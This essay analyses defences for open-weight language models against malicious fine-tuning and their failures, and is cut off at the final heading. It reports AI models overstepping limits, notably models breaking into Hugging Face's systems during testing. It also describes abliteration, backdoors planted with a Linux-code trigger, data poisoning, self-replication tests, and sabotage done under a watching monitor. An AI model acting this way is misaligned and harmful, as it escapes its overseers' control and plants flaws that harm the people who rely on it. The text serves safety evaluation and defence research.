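*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). It adjusts a model's weights so that the model will still behave well after someone has fine-tuned it to behave badly, which ordinary safety training doesn't try to do.

The team first give the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training. They then repeat the following steps several hundred times:

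1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful material, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how harmful the copy has become.
3. Work out which change to the weights would have left the attacked copy less harmful, and apply it to the original.
4. In the same update, penalise any loss of the original's ordinary abilities.

If θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, the training looks for the θ that makes this sum as small as possible:

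λ₁ × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

The average is over the simulated attacks. L_TR is large when the attacked copy is harmful, L_retain is large when the model has lost ordinary ability, and the two λs weight these terms. The second term is needed because a model with random weights would resist tampering very well but be useless.

The choice of L_TR made a large difference. When the team rewarded the model for making the attacker's training error as large as possible, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of each simulated attack, but the attacker then brought it back down. For hazardous knowledge, rewarding the model for staying as uncertain as possible about the next word after an attack worked better, and eventually came to hinder the attacker throughout the simulated run.

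Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR to protect refusals and, separately, to suppress knowledge relevant to biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking. They tested it against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, many of which they had not used in training, and reported that it withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps. They assumed an attacker with limited computing power who might, for example, fine-tune for 500 steps.

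### Attacks by other researchers

TAR did not hold up well when other researchers examined it. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined several defences against fine-tuning and cautioned against relying on them too much. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, write that in earlier results, trivial adjustments to the fine-tuning were enough to break models with such defences. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, left TAR out of their comparisons. They considered it expensive and delicate, and cited findings by Qi and colleagues and by Che and colleagues that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and less capable.

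Small changes can matter this much because TAR prepares a model only for attacks like the simulated ones, a limitation that Casper and colleagues also note in related methods. An attacker who changes the data or the size of the training steps may move the weights in a direction that the simulated attacks didn't cover. Qi and colleagues advise developers of defences to limit their claims to a well-defined attacker they have rigorously examined.

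The largest of these tests, reported in the paper *TamperBench*, attracted attention in August 2026. According to the University of Waterloo's announcement, *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026), researchers had defeated the safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested. The announcement describes the models as "leading", but none has more than about eight billion parameters, and five are versions of the same Llama model with different defences added. In preliminary runs on two larger models, however, with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples worked about as well as it had on the small ones.

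The researchers ran nine kinds of attack on each model, with 40 combinations of settings per attack. They scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The most damaging attack raised every model's harmfulness score above 0.74, and the undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90.

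The limit on lost ability matters because a model that has lost much of its ability can still look dangerous. It may agree to every request but give little useful help. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B for harmfulness alone cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

The TAR model was the most resistant of the five defended Llamas, with a worst score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But even before any attack, it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Some of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. A developer who wants people to use its model is unlikely to accept such a large drop.

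The team also applied seven defences themselves, each to three models. Most made little difference against malicious attacks. Two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 10% and still left the models highly compliant after an attack.

The defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. After the researchers tuned a defence called Booster against this attack, it cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, the models with tuned defences still scored at least 0.82 for harmfulness. Defences like this might protect a company that fine-tunes a model on carelessly chosen data, but they wouldn't stop someone trying to remove the safeguards.

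A defence that fails late in an attack can look sound if testers stop early, as TAR's first choice of L_TR shows. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) presents a second toolkit that checks the model throughout the attacker's fine-tuning instead of only before and after.

### Attacks that need no training

Kuo and colleagues asked whether an attacker needs to fine-tune a defended model. They tested two defences, TAR and SEAM. SEAM is designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general ability. Their main attack was abliteration, which edits the weights to cancel the pattern behind refusals. The table shows how often an eight-billion-parameter Llama model complied with requests from three standard sets of harmful requests, before and after abliteration.

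| Defence | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM offered almost no protection. TAR did better, but its figures are doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper, an attack that should be the same succeeds 68% of the time on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench. The TAR model also complied with more HarmBench requests than the undefended model did before any attack.

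The researchers edited the model in 96 ways and counted a success if any version complied, so the rates for abliteration assume a patient attacker. That assumption made little difference, since the ten most promising versions, chosen using a separate set of requests, recovered 85% of the full success rate on average. A second attack, which begins the model's answer with a few agreeable words, raised the rates by at most nine percentage points when used alone.

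Kuo and colleagues attribute the result to the defences keeping training from removing refusals but leaving the harmful knowledge in place. They propose adding simulated abliteration to the defender's training, which reduced the attacks' success by 10% to 20%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* also objects to judging defences by fine-tuning alone, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources.

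The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that all 13 abliterated models in a recent Tech Against Terrorism survey failed. Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to measure how hard a model's safeguards are to remove before releasing it, and to publish the results. It also wants them to filter hazardous knowledge out of the training data, which would leave less for an attacker to uncover.

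### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tested such filtering by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads). The models differed only in their training text. One learned from the full dataset, and the others from text without material related to biological threats.

To filter the training text, the team used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 biology documents, and a simple program then flagged training documents containing at least two of them. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. A less strict version did the same for most of the training, but in the final phase it used a small classifier to check the flagged documents and kept those classed as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for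 training.

The team measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-way multiple-choice questions on topics that are harmless in themselves but close to what a bioweapon maker would need to know. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model judges each answer separately, so it can't compare them.

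On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They retained some ability on the ordinary multiple-choice questions, and their scores on tests unrelated to biology did not drop.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over about 10,000 steps. The models still resisted, whereas earlier defences had failed within a few hundred steps at most. This is the best result for any defence discussed here. It makes sense because a filtered model has to learn the material for the first time, while fine-tuning can quickly uncover knowledge that a safeguard has hidden.

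The attack was nevertheless cheap. Each run took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or roughly $100 at an illustrative $3 per chip-hour. The attacker in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss could spend at least $1 million on computing, about 10,000 times as much. Resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is therefore not evidence that filtering would stop that attacker. Casper and colleagues doubt that resistance to thousands of steps is much of a barrier by itself, and say it is unclear how much the difficulty of getting suitable training data would add.

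O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on false information about biological threats, to try to suppress their knowledge more than filtering alone did. This failed, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspect that even incorrect biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### What filtered models can look up

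The main weakness O'Brien and colleagues report is that a filtered model can use dangerous information when someone supplies it. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models did well, even though they had learned little about the subject in training.

Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, stopped models from using the summaries. But this protection is added after the main training, and fine-tuning removed it. None of the defences the team tried, alone or in combination, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

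O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the dangerous text, a person could use the tool without the model, so the model adds little. This argument is reasonable for misuse but less so for a misaligned model acting alone, where the danger depends on whether the model itself can find the text and act on it.

Reading a summary and answering a question about it is also much easier than planning an experiment from scattered sources. Human experts search their field better than novices because they know what to look for and can tell when a source is wrong. Casper and colleagues think the same may apply to language models, but they know of no direct test on large ones. If the same does apply, filtering would still handicap a model with a browser, and the model would catch up less easily than the open-book result suggests.

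### Why less biology text made no visible difference to gpt-oss

OpenAI had also limited the biology in gpt-oss's training text, with a much less impressive result. According to Wallace and colleagues, the company reused a filter from GPT-4o that removes hazardous material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half.

These cuts made no visible difference in the comparison with o4-mini, whose biology data the company had not cut in the same way. Even after the same anti-refusal training, o4-mini was no better at biology. The two models do about equally well on GPQA and on AIME, a mathematics competition, so o4-mini should have been better at biology if the cuts mattered.

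This doesn't necessarily contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every document on the subject, while the OpenAI comparison mostly concerns halving the number. Suppose 1,000 training documents explain a particular laboratory method. A filter that catches 99% of them leaves ten, while halving them leaves 500, which may be plenty for a large model to learn the method.

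The comparison may not test OpenAI's filter. Wallace and colleagues name the halving as the difference between the two models. Because the filter came from an older model, o4-mini's training text may have gone through it too. If so, both models lacked the most hazardous documents, and similar scores wouldn't show what removing them achieved.

o4-mini and gpt-oss could also differ in many ways besides the amount of biology text in their training, and those differences could affect their biology scores. An advantage elsewhere in gpt-oss's training could have hidden a loss from the missing data. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by training matched models that differed only in their training text.

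Model size might also matter, because larger models can often learn more from each example. The larger gpt-oss model is about 17 times the size of the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering. They also leave open whether a model could piece together dangerous knowledge from documents that each look harmless.

The choice of tests could also explain some of the difference. WMDP-Bio mainly tests recall of facts, while OpenAI's main biology tests also include finding errors in experiments. That task benefits from general reasoning, which filtering is not meant to weaken.

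*Deep Ignorance* is better evidence that thorough filtering can work, because its comparison is better controlled. The gpt-oss result is a warning that a developer can say it filtered its data and still release a model that knows about as much biology as before. Developers rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to tell whether the filtering worked. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the companies that mentioned filtering had said precisely what they removed, how much of it, or how they checked the result.

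### Knowledge and tendencies

Casper and colleagues reviewed the experiments on filtering and found that its success depends on what the developer wants to remove. Filtering seems to build a durable safeguard when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but it does not when it removes text that shows a simple tendency, such as toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. It has also failed for some narrow scientific topics.

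This is probably because a tendency takes very little training to teach. A model that can recognize honest advice already has most of what it needs to give dishonest advice, and developers couldn't remove every example of dishonesty from its training data without also removing much ordinary writing. Virology, by contrast, consists of thousands of facts and methods that a model has to learn separately.

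Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned open-weight models on insecure code for 43 weight updates, which was enough to misalign the two most susceptible models. O'Brien and colleagues used about 10,000 updates in their attack and still failed to restore the missing biology knowledge. The difference in the amount of training is large, though the experiments used different models and measured different things.

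*Alignment Pretraining* gives more direct evidence, since training a model on extra text about well-behaved AI did not protect it from misalignment caused by narrow fine-tuning. Such text should affect misalignment more directly than removing virology papers does, so removing those papers is unlikely to prevent it.

A biology filter could still limit what the misaligned model knows. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, and the models' knowledge of biological threats did not increase. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working under the same treatment, even though the articles had nothing to do with biological threats. Training for misalignment usually contains no virology either, so it would probably leave a filtered model ignorant, while it might accidentally bring back knowledge that a later defence had only suppressed. (Bad medical advice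 is closer to biology than most Wikipedia articles are, so someone should check that case separately.)

This protection would be weaker if the people making the misaligned model wanted it to know biology. They could train it on the missing material before or after making it misaligned, and could ask a stronger model to explain the subject. They could also start with another company's unfiltered model, since filtering limits only fine-tunes of the filtered model.

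Cybersecurity is harder to filter than biology. Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering can remove an ability closely tied to a useful one, as attacking computer systems is to defending them. A model that has never read about software flaws would be poor at fixing them. Weak general competence at long tasks held gpt-oss back in OpenAI's hacking tests, and filtering would also not preserve that limit, because developers are trying to improve this competence for other purposes.

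### Defences against training for misalignment

None of these studies of tamper-resistant models trained a defended model to be misaligned and then checked whether the defence had held. Tamirisa and colleagues tested hazardous knowledge and refusals, O'Brien and colleagues tested biology, and both *TamperBench* and Kuo and colleagues scored compliance with harmful requests. Someone may have run such a test elsewhere, but it isn't among the nine attacks in *TamperBench*, which is meant to standardise the field.

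Compliance with harmful requests is a poor measure of misalignment, as Betley and colleagues' comparison of jailbroken models with models fine-tuned on insecure code showed. A defence could preserve every refusal and still let the model become misaligned.

In principle, a developer could adapt TAR to resist misaligned fine-tuning. The simulated attacks would train copies of the model on material such as insecure code or bad medical advice, and L_TR would measure how often the copies gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments used 43 updates, well below the several hundred that TAR's inventors said it could withstand. But training on insecure code, financial advice or tips on extreme sports can cause misalignment, as can rewarding a model for cheating. A defence that failed when attackers made trivial changes to the same kind of fine-tuning would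 probably struggle with that variety.

SEAM suggests a different approach. If training a model to be misaligned also destroyed its general ability, people could still make misaligned models, but these would be too incompetent to do much harm. *TamperBench* tested a similar idea, called Self-Degraded Defense, against ordinary harmful fine-tuning. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the defence failed against careful tampering. Attackers made the defended models almost as harmful as undefended ones, and the models lost no more than a tenth of their general ability.

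Filtering would be easier to test, because O'Brien and colleagues have published both their filtered and unfiltered models. A researcher could train matching pairs on the same misalignment data, then compare how misaligned they became and how well they answered questions about dangerous biology, with and without reference documents. The models have not been trained as chat assistants, so the researcher would have to do that first. They are large enough for the experiment, since Turner and colleagues produced misalignment in models with only half a billion parameters.

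## Which dangers of a misaligned model do biology and cyber tests leave out?

Biology and cybersecurity tests leave out several skills that a misaligned model could use for its own ends: AI research, long unsupervised work, copying itself, sabotage and persuasion. They also measure little of the harm that a modestly capable model can do when somebody trusts it. For the misaligned fine-tunes people can make today, this second omission is probably the more serious one. Training a harmful behavior into an open-weight model can cost less than $100, and the people who install the model may have no good way to notice.

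### The missing self-improvement test

OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement alongside biology and cybersecurity, but didn't maliciously fine-tune gpt-oss for it. Wallace and colleagues say this is because they judged gpt-oss to be far below the High threshold and thought a little more training was unlikely to add much to the skills involved, such as planning a long job, using tools and seeing the job through. OpenAI did test the ordinary model, without extra training, on software engineering and on reproducing AI research papers.

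The hacking experiments support the second reason. Training on security puzzles barely helped gpt-oss, which managed its time badly and used tools clumsily. Those faults would ruin a machine-learning experiment just as easily. An attacker who could fix them across all kinds of tasks would have built a better general-purpose AI agent, which is what the large AI companies spend most of their money trying to do.

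Still, the hacking scores are only indirect evidence of how much gpt-oss would have gained from fine-tuning for self-improvement. OpenAI could have built a self-improvement version much as it built the hacking version, because a program can grade much of AI engineering as easily as a hacking puzzle, for example by timing a training run or checking whether a new model scores higher than the old one.

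The first reason depends on the starting model, so it must be rechecked for each new one. Digital Trends reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2026, came close behind the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol on several benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure self-improvement as OpenAI defines it, but a gain from fine-tuning that is too small to matter for gpt-oss could take a stronger model over the threshold. Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

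AI agents can already do some of this engineering. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) describes an experiment at Purdue and Stony Brook universities that used two closed Anthropic models as agents. The researchers told an agent what behaviour they wanted in another model, and the agent worked out which of that model's weights to change, without training it. Each altered model cost less than $30. The target models were small and the task was narrow, so this is a long way from replacing a research engineer.

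Self-improvement could also undermine the limit M + E on misaligned fine-tunes, which covers only models made within a fixed budget that includes skilled labour. A model that can do research engineering supplies skilled labour of its own. If it improved itself, the limit might not cover the resulting model, even though no person had spent more than the budget.

### Working alone

A misaligned model pursuing its own aims has to complete a long task by itself. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists long-range autonomy, self-replication and undermining safeguards as research categories, which the company thinks might lead to severe harm but which don't yet meet its conditions for full tracking. A company can therefore follow the framework without running a worst-case test of any of them.

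METR measures autonomy by the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In November 2025 it put Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight predecessor of Kimi K3, at about 54 minutes, with a range of 25 to 100. The tasks are mostly software jobs with a clear right answer, and a model might do worse at messier work. But METR tested the model as released, and Kimi K3 is newer and stronger, so 54 minutes is too low for the best open-weight models now.

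An agent can do harm on its own without being deliberately trained to be misaligned. The software developer Willison recounts that OpenAI's closed models, which nobody had trained to be misaligned, broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing them. Willison also quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who thought an open-weight model from 2025 could have done the same in most networks, given software built for the purpose.

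Ptacek's view is an opinion. Gpt-oss's scores of zero on OpenAI's practice networks count against it but don't refute it, because OpenAI gave the model only basic tools. A test of autonomy would have to give it better tools.

### Obtaining resources and copying itself

A model that can copy itself to computers its owner doesn't control is hard to switch off. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute published *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks that test the parts of this ability: obtaining money and computing power, getting the model's own weights, setting up a copy, and keeping it running.

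Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model, did best of the models the institute tested. It had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on nine of the 20 in their hardest versions. The models could rent computers and write programs that spread themselves, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that they were not yet a credible threat.

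An open-weight model can obtain its own weights more easily than a closed model can. A closed model has to steal them from its developer's servers, whereas a copy of gpt-oss can download them. A misaligned fine-tune may consist of the public weights and a small adapter, in which case it would only have to secretly copy the adapter.

Researchers at Fudan University reported in December 2024 that two open-weight models could start working copies of themselves. Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 50% of trials and Qwen2.5 72B in 90%. The weights were already on the machine, though, so the models didn't have to find or pay for anywhere to run. Starting a second copy of a program is routine, and these results are weak evidence of whether a model could survive on its own.

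To survive, a model would have to pay for the chips it runs on. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour for the one chip it needs, a copy of the larger gpt-oss model would cost about $1,440 a month. The model would have to earn or steal that much for every copy, without anyone closing its accounts. A much larger model might be better at making money but would need many chips, so the most capable open-weight models would also be the most expensive to run.

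A misaligned model doesn't have to do any of this itself if people copy it willingly. A popular fine-tune on a sharing site can end up on thousands of machines whose owners pay for the electricity.

### Sabotage

Sabotage means doing a trusted job badly on purpose, or doing something harmful alongside it. The model must be skilled enough at the job that people keep using it, and it must avoid being caught. Malicious fine-tuning tests for hacking measure neither ability, because a capture-the-flag puzzle gives the model no legitimate work to do and no supervisor reads its output.

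*SHADE-Arena* (Kutasov et al., 2025) comes closer. The researchers gave a model an ordinary task and a harmful one to carry out secretly, while a second model watched for suspicious behavior. The first model succeeded only if it finished both tasks undetected. The highest success rate was 27%, again from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The test measures how well a model can plan sabotage when instructed to.

A trainer can do the planning instead. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada, who works for the security company AISLE, planted the same backdoor in five open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition its maker has chosen. Mada trained the models to fix software bugs and to add one unrequested line whenever the code was part of the Linux operating system. The line was harmless and only printed a message.

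Most runs used 2,500 training examples. About a third of the examples showed the extra line, and the rest showed ordinary repairs, many to code that closely resembled Linux. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one graphics chip and cost about $30.

He then tested each model on 941 repair requests. All five added the line to all 613 Linux repairs and to none of the other 328, and the repairs were correct. With no failures in 328 independent trials, the true rate at which a model adds the line to other repairs is probably below 1%. The Linux result is a little weaker than it looks, because the 463 requests about files the models hadn't seen in training covered only four files. AISLE sells security software, so it has an interest in alarming people about this.

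Even so, the experiment directly tested gpt-oss for a danger that OpenAI's tests didn't cover. The model didn't demonstrate any skill at deception, since Mada had chosen both the target and the extra line. Yet a reviewer who checked only whether the fault was gone would have approved the repair. A model's low score on planning sabotage is therefore little reassurance, because someone else may plan it for the model.

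A real attacker would have a harder time than Mada did because an exploitable flaw, unlike a message that says "Hacked", has to fit the surrounding code and get past a careful reader. Mada thinks models could learn to write such flaws too, but he didn't test it.

### Persuasion

A persuasive model could talk a supervisor into giving it more access, or win over many strangers. OpenAI used to track persuasion as a severe risk but dropped it from the 2025 version of its framework, leaving it to other policies. The gpt-oss study doesn't measure persuasion.

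In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people and measured how much the people's opinions changed. Training for persuasion raised the effect by as much as 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Both mattered more than model size. When a second model picked the most persuasive of several draft replies, Llama 3.1 8B was roughly as persuasive as GPT-4o.

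Further training hardly improved gpt-oss at hacking, but persuasion seems to behave differently, so small gains in cybersecurity don't show that gains in persuasion would also be small. If a small open-weight model can catch up with a much larger closed one this easily, a test of the released version could greatly underestimate how persuasive a determined person could make it.

The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate, which would be a drawback for an honest developer but not for someone making a deceptive model. The experiment doesn't show how dangerous such a model would be, because people who agree to discuss politics in a study have little to lose by changing their minds. An engineer would have more reason to be suspicious of a model's request for a password.

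### A model that someone trusts

In 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the software security company Semgrep, fine-tuned an open-weight model to write insecure code, according to Digital Trends. She first trained the model to change its JavaScript style even when told not to. When that worked, she trained it on ten poisoned examples, after which it reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100.

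She seems to have given her own account in remarks online. Assodigitale's *Ricercatrice dimostra quanto sia facile avvelenare i modelli AI open-weight* quotes her as writing "I did a proper backdoor". Dir.bg's *Отравянето на отворени AI модели струва под 100 долара* carries a comment in Bulgarian in which she doubts that benchmarks and promises of secure code are enough reason to trust models that people fine-tune online and advertise as a way to save money.

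None of these reports names the model, gives the number of requests she tested it on, or defines "reliably". They also don't describe a trigger, so it is unclear whether the model wrote bad code all the time or only under some condition. That matters because a model that always writes the same flaw is much easier to catch. Mada's experiment is better evidence of what a careful attacker could do.

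The small number of examples is still believable, because teaching a tendency takes little training and a model that writes software has already read plenty of faulty code. In 2025, Anthropic and its partners found that about 250 poisoned documents in the original training text were enough to plant a low-stakes backdoor in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and that the number of documents needed hardly changed with model size.

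Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to corrupt. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, a study of 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, reports the same pattern when only part of the fine-tuning data is harmful. If the pattern holds for current models, choosing a more capable open-weight model does not protect a company against a corrupted one and may increase the risk.

Where a model is used can matter more than how capable it is. Faisal reports that the agents in the Purdue and Stony Brook experiment planted backdoors in models used for content moderation and for reading text in images. One of these models had only half a billion parameters. A model that small would be hopeless at virology and hacking, but a platform that relies on it to block harmful pictures could let through any picture with a mark people can't see. The researchers reported success rates of up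 to 100%.

A model could put many flaws into software through ordinary access, without breaking into anything. As a rough example, suppose a company accepts 2,000 code changes a year from a model that slips a flaw into one in a hundred. If reviewers catch 95% of those 20 flaws, one gets through. If 1,000 companies use the same model this way, about 1,000 flaws get through each year, and the person who planted them knows what to look for.

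### How a corrupted model might reach people

Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often result from several rounds of modification and sharing in different countries, so one person along the way can introduce a harmful behaviour, and it is then hard to establish who was responsible. The thousands of uncensored text models they mention are easier to recognise because they are openly described as uncensored.

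*The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) argues that a company that runs a model on its own computers to keep its data in-house is still exposed to a misaligned model. The agent built around the model has tools for using the company's files and systems, so the model has access to them wherever it runs.

flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a reply to Paxton-Fear's employer, argues that a hostile fine-tune doesn't affect people who stay with the official release. A user can detect any change by comparing the file with the one the developer published. This defence works well for an official model from a developer the user trusts, but it can't help someone who wants a specialised fine-tune from a stranger or who suspects the developer.

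The forum post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* also doubts that cheaply fine-tuned models of this kind would make it into serious use. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) acknowledges no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. This is reassuring about the past, but less so than it would be for ordinary software, because the Semgrep post also says that nobody can reliably detect such tampering, and an undiscovered backdoor leaves no public evidence.

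Backdoor detection may improve. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes properties of backdoors that could be used to build a practical scanner for open-weight models. Mada thinks defenders will have to examine a model's internal activity, because its output looks clean until the trigger condition is met. A scanner that finds one kind of trigger could still miss a condition as broad as "this code belongs to Linux".

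### Could a human misuser do as much?

The claim that a person misusing an obedient model could do as much harm as a misaligned model depends on both models having the same access. For example, a criminal who asks gpt-oss for flawed code gets a file on his own computer, but a company that installs his poisoned fine-tune puts the same flaw into its own product and may not notice.

The criminal is still the one doing the harm, and he could have hidden malicious code in an ordinary software package instead. People have long found ways to get strangers to install things without AI. But companies have established ways of inspecting packages and tracing where they came from, and they can't read a model's weights in the same way. The fine-tune can also act differently in each place it is installed, so the criminal doesn't have to write a separate attack for each victim.

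A misaligned model can be dangerous even when nobody means any harm. A research group might publish a deliberately misaligned model with a clear warning, and someone else might merge it into another model and leave the warning out. A developer might reward a model carelessly during training and never notice what it has learned. The person who installs either model gives it access they would not give a stranger.

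So the claim about human misusers holds for the model's skill but not for the harm it could do. OpenAI's results may show the limit of how ingenious a flaw written by a misaligned gpt-oss could be, but they can't show the limit of how much damage a simple flaw, which gpt-oss could easily write, would do in an important system.

### What a wider test would look like

A developer could extend malicious fine-tuning to most of these dangers by training a separate version of the starting model for each.

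| Danger | What the testers would train | What they would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Engineering tasks that a program can grade, such as speeding up a training run | How much skilled research time the model saves |
| Working alone | Long jobs with no hints | The length of job it finishes half the time |
| Copying itself | Renting computers and keeping copies running, on an imitation network with imitation money | How many stages it completes without help, and how long the copies last |
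| Sabotage | Doing a real job and a harmful one while a monitor watches | How often it completes both unnoticed |
| Persuasion | Conversations, scored by how far people change their minds | The change in opinion, compared with a skilled person's effect |
| Trusted access | A hidden harmful habit in an otherwise useful model | The cost of planting it, and how often normal reviews miss it |

Trusted access needs a different kind of result from the others, because no score can predict how much people will trust a model after its release. Testers could instead put the model to work in a simulated company, increase its access in steps, and record how much damage gets past the reviewers at each step. A developer would then know which uses were safe only with better checks. It couldn't enforce those checks after release, but it could warn users.

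The versions should also be tested in combination, because the skills support one another. A model that can copy itself but can't earn money soon runs out of computing power, but if it can also persuade people, it may get someone to pay for more.

Such a test would be more hazardous than the one OpenAI ran. The biology version of gpt-oss answered dangerous questions, but it had no tendency to act unless someone asked. In the new test, a model would be rewarded for escaping, hiding from a monitor or manipulating people, which would strengthen its tendency to do these things as well as its skill at them. As in emergent misalignment, the bad behavior may also spread to other tasks, and a model that learned to sabotage a practice task might sabotage the test.

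More realistic tests are harder to run safely. An imitation network that is simple enough to be safe may be too simple to show what the model could do on the real internet, but connecting the model to the real internet gives it a way to escape. Persuasion is hard to test for another reason, since the only convincing way to measure it is to let the model try to change real people's minds.

Wallace and colleagues didn't release their dangerous versions and described the training only in outline. A wider test would need at least that much secrecy, along with isolated computers and harmless stand-ins, such as Mada's printed message, wherever those are enough. The testers could also keep the skills in separate models and never build one that has them all. That would be much safer, but they would have to estimate from the separate models what the combined skills could do, which is what they would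 most need to know.

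## Do the tests cover the open-weight models available now?

OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning results cover only gpt-oss-120b, and much stronger open-weight models have come out since August 2025. Thinking Machines Lab has described a narrower test of its two Inkling models but did not publish the scores. The Chinese company Z.ai reported no such test in the model card for GLM-5.3, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2026. Someone who wants to make a misaligned fine-tune can therefore easily start from a model whose worst-case risks nobody has publicly measured.

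A ceiling measured on one model doesn't carry over to another, even in the same family, because the second model learned from different text and may respond differently to the same training. OpenAI didn't maliciously fine-tune the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Its ceiling is presumably lower, but size is an unreliable guide. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling-Small, with 276 billion parameters, solves 80.2% of a standard set of programming problems, while the full Inkling, with 975 billion, solves 77.6%.

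### What Thinking Machines tested

When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines released Inkling and Inkling-Small in July 2026 and reported a fine-tuning study of both.

Thinking Machines Lab trained versions of the two models to comply with harmful requests, then ran its own tests of whether they could help with hacking or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the company, these versions gave no new help and were comparable to existing open-weight models.

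Thinking Machines describes anti-refusal training, but not the further training in biology and hacking that OpenAI also did. The omission may not matter much in biology, since most of gpt-oss's improvement there came from removing refusals and adding a browser, but Inkling might respond to biology training quite differently. Without the further training, the measured ceiling is probably lower than it would have been, and the elicitation gap correspondingly larger.

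The company also gives no scores for these tests. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) has a long table of results for programming, science, images and audio, but covers dangerous capabilities in a few sentences. Outsiders have to take the conclusion on trust, and they can't compare a later fine-tune's scores with the company's.

The tests went further than OpenAI's in one respect. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, had early access to Inkling and examined it for scheming, sabotage and the ability to recognise a test. Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was "materially below frontier capabilities" in this area, but again published no figures. In early August 2026, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page listed assessments of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models but none of Inkling.

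Thinking Machines doesn't mention giving Apollo a version of Inkling trained to sabotage or deceive, so the result seems to apply to Inkling as its developer trained it. Training Inkling to be misaligned would change the tendencies Apollo looked for, and might also make the model better at acting on them.

Inkling is also not the strongest model available. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, Thinking Machines reports scores of 63.8% for Inkling and 82.7% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Even a complete test of Inkling would be weak evidence about the worst case for GLM-5.2.

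### Stronger models

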